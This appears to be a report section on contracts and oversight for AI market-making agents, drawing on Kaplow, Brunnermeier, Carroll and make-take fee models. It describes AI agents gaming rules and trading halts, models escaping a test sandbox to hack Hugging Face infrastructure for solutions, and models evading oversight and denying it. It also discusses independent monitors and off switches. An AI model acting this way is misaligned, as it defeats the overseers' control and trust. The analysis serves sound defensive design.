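An issuer that can't fully trust an agent's record or test results still has to sign a contract. The contract can spell out the agent's duties in advance, or it can set a general requirement, such as "act as a prudent market maker would", and leave an arbitrator to decide after a crash what that required. Lawyers call the detailed kind a rule and the general kind a standard. This report calls the general kind an "open-ended standard" to avoid confusion with absolute and comparative standards, both of which an issuer can write as rules.

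### Frequent duties and rare ones

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule usually takes more work to write than an open-ended standard, because somebody has to decide its content in advance. A standard usually takes more work to use, because people have to guess what it requires before they act and an adjudicator has to decide what it requires afterwards. Detailed rules are therefore worth writing for conduct that happens often, while rare and varied conduct takes less work to judge case by case.

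Suppose a good rule for one kind of crash costs $50,000 to research and draft, and judging an agent's conduct in a crash under an open-ended standard costs $30,000 more than applying a rule. If the issuer expects five crashes of the same kind in ten years, the rule saves $150,000 and is worth writing. But if there are 20 kinds of crash and the issuer can't tell which five will occur, it needs 20 rules, which cost $1 million and save the same $150,000. A rule about the ordinary spread is a much better investment, because it applies during nearly all of the 720 hours in a month.

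Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out what it requires. That counts against open-ended standards in a crash, when an agent has only minutes to work out what an arbitrator will later consider prudent.

### Agents that understand their judges

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) reaches a different conclusion about rare events. He wrote the paper for a meeting of central bankers in August 2026, and it is mostly about regulators and central banks. But an issuer that hires an AI agent is in a similar position.

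His central idea is asymmetric understanding. He says someone understands a thing if their model of it gives the right answers to the relevant questions, and adding more correct detail wouldn't change those answers. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric if one understands how the other will respond, while the other's best model of the first is systematically wrong. Asymmetric understanding goes further than a difference in information. Two bond traders may know different facts about the economy, but each knows what the other means by a rise in interest rates.

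Brunnermeier's example is a March 2016 game of Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake and only later saw how strong it was. The asymmetry disappeared once they had worked out the move's logic.

An AI agent that has learned from vast amounts of human writing may be good at predicting what regulators and arbitrators will do, even though they can't tell why it made a particular trade. It can use this advantage to find gaps in the rules, and more detailed rules give it more potential gaps to search for. Predictable discretion doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can learn the pattern from past decisions. Brunnermeier therefore recommends blunt, strict rules with few conditions and no exceptions. He thinks the only uncertainty an authority can still use is genuine randomness within announced limits.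 An issuer could apply this by auditing the agent's records for ten randomly chosen hours each month.

He also has doubts about emergency controls. He accepts that trading halts have helped to contain flash crashes, because they give people time to work out what is happening and return to the market. But AI traders could exploit a halt like any other rule. They could add to the rush to trade before a halt begins, trigger one to lock out rivals, or take positions that will profit when trading resumes.

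Switching off AI traders altogether could be worse. It would interrupt their hedges, set off demands for collateral and remove much of the market's liquidity. Once a market depends on AI traders, nobody may dare to switch them off, so Brunnermeier calls the off switch an illusion. He proposes keeping a separate, slower venue for human traders, where essential business could continue when the AI traders stop.

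Brunnermeier concedes that these measures have drawbacks. Blunt rules penalise good risks along with bad ones, and he says of adopting them, "that is a retreat, and it should be named as one." Separate venues make markets less efficient in normal times. Discretion remains valuable when something happens that the rule-makers did not foresee. He describes the policy proposals as speculative preparation for an extreme scenario, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

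### Each argument against the other's assumptions

Judging conduct afterwards works only if the judge can find out what happened. If an arbitrator can't tell an AI agent that left the market for a good reason from one that misread its data, the review will cost more and get more cases wrong than Kaplow's comparison suggests. Asking the agents won't settle the question. Brunnermeier points out that a model's account of its reasoning is another output and may not describe what caused the decision. But an arbitrator can check what each agent bought, at what price and when, so an open-ended standard is more workable if it concerns the agent's actions rather than its reasons.

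Brunnermeier's argument applies only to agents that have the better understanding. Anyone can calculate what a constant-product pool will do, so a detailed rule for one is safe. The argument doesn't apply to erratic agents either, because the definition requires an agent to understand something. The six AI systems that Wan and colleagues tested caught only two of 21 stress cases between them, which doesn't suggest a deep understanding of markets, though predicting an arbitrator may be easier than predicting a price.

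There is better evidence that AI agents can get around restrictions set by their testers. Brunnermeier cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that its models used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet during a test of their hacking skills. They then broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's solutions. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks, but it had meant to block direct internet access.

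Learning to predict how someone will use their discretion also takes examples. A central bank has published decades of speeches, minutes and decisions, while an issuer that reviews one crash every two years gives an agent very little to learn from. But if the issuer uses a widely available AI model as its reviewer, the agent's developer could show the same model thousands of imaginary crashes and see what it accepts.

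An agent can game blunt rules as well. If a rule lets it leave the market after losing $500,000, it could buy tokens at inflated prices from a firm its owner secretly controls, lose $500,000 in the first minute and leave. Brunnermeier's complaint about trading halts applies to any rule with a clear threshold. A blunt rule can also be badly wrong in an unusual crash, for example by forcing an agent to keep quoting when its prices are nonsense.

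The two positions can be reconciled. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a command is from when someone supplies the detail. Brunnermeier mainly worries about detail that an agent can study in advance. An issuer can therefore set a simple duty before a crash and examine the agent's conduct in detail afterwards, as long as the examination can't cancel the duty.

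### Paying a fixed share

Brunnermeier supports his case for simple rules with a 2015 theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll. It concerns a principal that doesn't know everything an agent could do and wants to protect itself against the worst case. Under the theorem's assumptions, the best contract pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces.

The guarantee behind this result takes only a few lines. Suppose the issuer knows one strategy the agent could use, which earns an average profit of Y and costs the agent c in effort and equipment. The agent receives a share s of the profit. It will choose some unknown strategy, with average profit Y′ and cost c′, only if it does at least as well:

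sY′ − c′ ≥ sY − c.

Since c′ can't be negative, this means that

Y′ ≥ Y − c/s,

and the issuer, which keeps the rest of the profit, gets an average of at least

(1 − s) × (Y − c/s).

If Y is $1 million, c is $40,000 and the agent's share is 20%, the issuer is guaranteed an average of at least $640,000, whatever other actions are available to the agent. No other share gives a higher guarantee in this case.

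A bonus for reaching a target protects the issuer much less than a fixed share does. Suppose the known strategy earns either $2 million or nothing, with equal probability, and the issuer pays $400,000 for any profit of at least $1 million. The average pay is the same as before, and the agent keeps an average of $160,000 after its costs. But if it finds a free strategy that earns exactly $1 million slightly more than 40% of the time, it will switch, and the issuer's average will fall to about $240,000. Under the fixed share, the agent can raise its average pay only by raising the average profit.

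The guarantee assumes that profit is never negative. A market maker can lose money, and it can pay its share of a loss only up to the amount it has put at stake. With a 20% share, a stake of $100,000 covers losses of up to $500,000, and the issuer bears everything beyond that. Let X be the average loss beyond $500,000 under the unknown strategy, counting zero when the loss is smaller. If the known strategy never loses that much, the issuer's guarantee becomes

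(1 − s) × (Y − c/s) − X,

so it falls by a dollar for every dollar of X. A 5% chance of losing all $10 million makes X equal to $475,000 and cuts the guarantee from $640,000 to $165,000. Strategies with hidden tail risk exploit exactly this. An enforced limit on losses keeps X small, so a fixed share works much better together with an absolute standard than alone.

Carroll's theorem is about how to pay an agent, not what to forbid, so it supports Brunnermeier's preference for simplicity more than his preference for strictness.

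### Who should bear the loss on inventory?

A fixed share treats a dollar lost to a market-wide fall the same as a dollar lost to careless quotes. The contract that El Euch and colleagues derive in *Optimal make-take fees for market making regulation* (2019) separates the two. In their model, an exchange earns a fee on every trade and wants the market maker to quote tight spreads because they attract more trades. The market maker's pay can depend on the trades and the market price but not on the quotes. El Euch and colleagues argue that exchanges record quotes less accurately than trades, and that a fast firm could exploit a quote-based contract by placing and cancelling orders at high speed. Both problems are also reasons not to rely on presence rules.

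If the exchange doesn't mind risk, the best contract is

pay = fixed sum + all trading fees − the market maker's gains from price changes on its inventory − a charge that depends on volatility.

The exchange collects the market maker's gains from price changes on the tokens it holds and covers its losses. If the market maker holds a million tokens and the price falls by ten cents, the exchange pays it $100,000, and the market maker pays the exchange the same amount if the price rises by ten cents. This leaves the market maker with the spreads and fees it earns, much as comparing it with a rebalancing strategy would.

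An exchange that dislikes risk takes over only part of it. Its share is

γ ÷ (γ + η),

where γ measures how much the market maker dislikes risk and η how much the exchange does. If they dislike it equally, they split it in half. In the running example, the agent that kept quoting lost $500,000 on its purchases, of which $25,000 came from slightly stale quotes and $475,000 from the later fall in price. If it had been trading with its own money under this contract, the exchange would have covered half of the $475,000, or $237,500. In El Euch and colleagues' own simulations, the exchange dislikes risk a hundred times as much as the market maker and takes over only about 1%.

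The contract also pays the market maker for the risk it keeps, at a rate proportional to the square of its inventory times the square of the volatility. If both double, the rate rises sixteenfold. The pay builds up while the market maker holds the inventory, so a firm that buys a million tokens and holds them for two hours earns far more of it than one that resells them within a minute. The payments per trade also vary, and encourage trades that bring the inventory back towards zero.

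In 5,000 simulated ten-minute sessions, the contract narrowed spreads and made trading cheaper for investors. The exchange earned more. The market maker was as well off as without the contract, because the researchers had set the fixed sum to ensure this.

These results may not carry over to a crash, because the model assumes constant volatility, no price jumps, and customers who don't know where the price is going. The market maker also stops buying once its inventory reaches a cap. Even within the model, the contract narrows the spread by less when volatility is higher. The contract is a good guide to dividing the risk of holding inventory, but not to how an issuer can keep an agent in the market when everyone is selling.

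*Optimal make take fees in a multi market maker environment* (Baldacci, Possamaï and Rosenbaum, 2021) extends the model to several market makers. Each chooses its best quotes given the others' quotes, and the exchange must offer them all the same contract, even if some dislike risk more than others. Adding market makers doesn't necessarily narrow the average spread, and beyond a certain number it lowers the exchange's profit. An issuer may still want a second firm in case the first fails, but it can't assume that a third or fourth will improve its quotes in ordinary conditions.

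Baldacci, Jusselin and Rosenbaum (2019), in *How to design a derivatives market?*, apply the same approach to a market maker that quotes many options at once. The market maker may not quote options that few people trade, so the exchange has to reward it for quoting those in particular. Similarly, an agent has little reason to offer quotes in a crash unless the contract specifically pays for them.

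### A contract for the next crash

The issuer in the running example could combine these ideas in five terms. The numbers are only illustrations.

- Whenever the price is more than 10% below its level an hour earlier, the agent must offer to buy and to sell at least $25,000 at a time, within 2% of the market price. This applies even if the agent had already left the market. The duty ends once trades on these terms have lost $500,000.
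- The issuer compares the agent's result with holding the original cash and tokens. It also compares the price of each trade with the market price one minute later, and the agent may lose at most 3% of the amount traded by this measure.
- The issuer records which other market makers in the same token kept quoting. This helps to explain why the agent left but never excuses it.
- The agent puts down a deposit of $250,000. It receives 20% of any gain compared with holding and pays 20% of any loss, up to a loss of $500,000. If it breaks the duty to quote, it forfeits $150,000.
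- The agent keeps a log of every order, cancellation and trade, the data it received and the version of its software. After a crash, a reviewer checks the log against the exchange's records and advises the issuer whether to hire the agent again. The reviewer can't cancel the $150,000 penalty unless the exchange itself had stopped accepting orders.

The last term partly satisfies both sides of the earlier disagreement. The duty and the penalty are blunt and strict, as Brunnermeier recommends. The rehiring decision is open-ended, as Kaplow's reasoning suggests for a rare event, so the reviewer can consider things that nobody foresaw when drafting the contract.

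The penalty has to be larger than the most the agent could lose by staying, which is $100,000 (20% of $500,000). If the penalty were $80,000, an agent that expected a severe crash would save money by leaving. The issuer also has to pay for the duty. If a crash happens every two years and costs the agent $60,000 on average, the agent needs at least $30,000 a year in extra fees to break even.

Requiring the agent to meet each term separately is safer than averaging the results into one score. In an average, hundreds of calm hours of good quoting could make up for leaving the market in the two hours that mattered most.

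### Two agents in the same crash

Suppose two agents with identical accounts work under this contract when the token falls 40% in two hours. Agent A stops quoting almost immediately and returns when the crash is over. Agent B keeps bidding and makes 32 purchases of $25,000 each, which leaves it with a million extra tokens bought at an average of 80 cents. They are worth 60 cents each at the end, so B loses $200,000 more than A. The market price one minute after each purchase averages 79 cents. Three of the four other market makers in the token also keep quoting.

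| | Agent A, which withdraws | Agent B, which keeps quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Account after the crash | $8.0 million | $7.8 million |
| Presence over the month | 99.7% | 100% |
| Duty to quote in stress | Broken | Met |
| Loss compared with holding | None | $200,000 |
| Loss one minute after purchases | No purchases | $10,000, or 1.25% |
| Other market makers that stayed | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Agent pays the issuer | $150,000 | $40,000 |
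| Issuer's total | $8.15 million | $7.84 million |

Agent A fails and Agent B passes. Both would have met a monthly presence target of 95%, and A would have ranked higher on profit. A looks worse when compared with its peers, because most of its rivals stayed in the market under the same conditions. If all of them had left, A would still have paid the penalty, but the reviewer would have had reason to check whether the firms shared a model or a data supplier.

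The issuer ends up $310,000 richer with the agent that failed. Of this, $110,000 is the difference between what the two agents paid the issuer, and the other $200,000 is the loss on B's purchases. An issuer shouldn't ask for this duty if an open market is worth less than $200,000 to it.

If the price had recovered fully, B's account would have ended at $10.2 million, and B would have earned $40,000 as its share of the gain. A's account would have ended at $10.0 million, and A would still have paid $150,000. Luck affects the amounts of money, but it doesn't affect which agent kept its promise.

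Agent C also buys a million tokens at an average of 80 cents and ends with $7.8 million. But its data feed had frozen, and the market price was already 65 cents when it made most of its purchases. One minute after those purchases, it had lost about $150,000, or 19% of what it spent. C fails the price test and should have stopped, even though its final balance is the same as B's.

### When the agent ought to stop

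A duty to stay in the market can conflict with a duty to stop when something is wrong. If the contract excuses every malfunction, a firm benefits from having one whenever a crash begins. The European rule creates a similar incentive, because it excuses a failed server but not a deliberate decision to leave. But a firm might leave a broken agent running to avoid the $150,000 penalty if the contract excuses no malfunctions.

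The issuer can avoid most of this conflict by requiring the firm to keep a quote in the market and the program to stop when it malfunctions. The firm then needs a simple backup program, with its own price feed, that can post the $25,000 quotes within a minute, and the contract would have to allow that gap in quoting. Stopping for a real fault carries no penalty, because the backup meets the firm's duty to quote. Faking a fault gains the firm little, because it still pays its share of the backup's losses.

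The agent shouldn't decide on its own whether it is working. Brunnermeier cites experiments designed to provoke misbehaviour, in which some AI models tried to disable or evade human oversight or denied having done so. A separate monitor that the agent can't change could stop the agent if, for example, the agent's quotes differ by more than 5% from two independent price feeds, or its record of its holdings doesn't match the exchange's. The monitor will sometimes be wrong, especially in a crash, when prices on different exchanges can be 10% apart. If a backup is in place, a false alarm means cruder quotes for a while rather than no quotes.

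The agent also needs to be stopped in stages. The monitor can cancel the agent's quotes immediately, but closing the hedges at the same moment causes the harm that Brunnermeier expects from an off switch. It is usually safer to leave the hedges in place until a person or the backup has taken over.

A person can then decide when to restart the agent. Brunnermeier warns that human approval achieves little if the person can't understand what they are approving, and that people who have to approve too much start approving automatically. A restart should therefore depend on facts the person can check, such as whether the agent's prices and holdings are correct again and whether somebody has found the fault.

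Brunnermeier also suggests designing AI systems to treat their stated objective as incomplete evidence of what people want. This gives them a reason to accept being stopped, so it could make an agent less likely to resist the monitor. But in a crash, an agent that is unsure what its principal wants might stop quoting to wait for instructions that nobody has time to give, so the issuer would still need the duty to quote.

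Backups can fail together, too. If all six market makers in a token use the same monitor, one false alarm could stop every agent at once. The six backups would then bid for a total of $150,000 of tokens, instead of the agents' usual $600,000. If all the backups came from one developer, a single fault could remove those bids as well. Using different developers reduces this risk for one token, and Brunnermeier's separate venue for human traders would serve a similar purpose for a whole market.

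A firm whose agent and backup both fail pays the $150,000 even if it wasn't careless. Kaplow associates this kind of overreach with rules. The issuer could let an arbitrator return some of the money to a blameless firm, but firms would then have a reason to prepare excuses, and AI agents may be very good at writing them. A fixed penalty is easier for an honest firm to plan for. If its agent and backup fail together in one crash out of 20, it pays an average of $7,500 per crash, which it can add to its fee.
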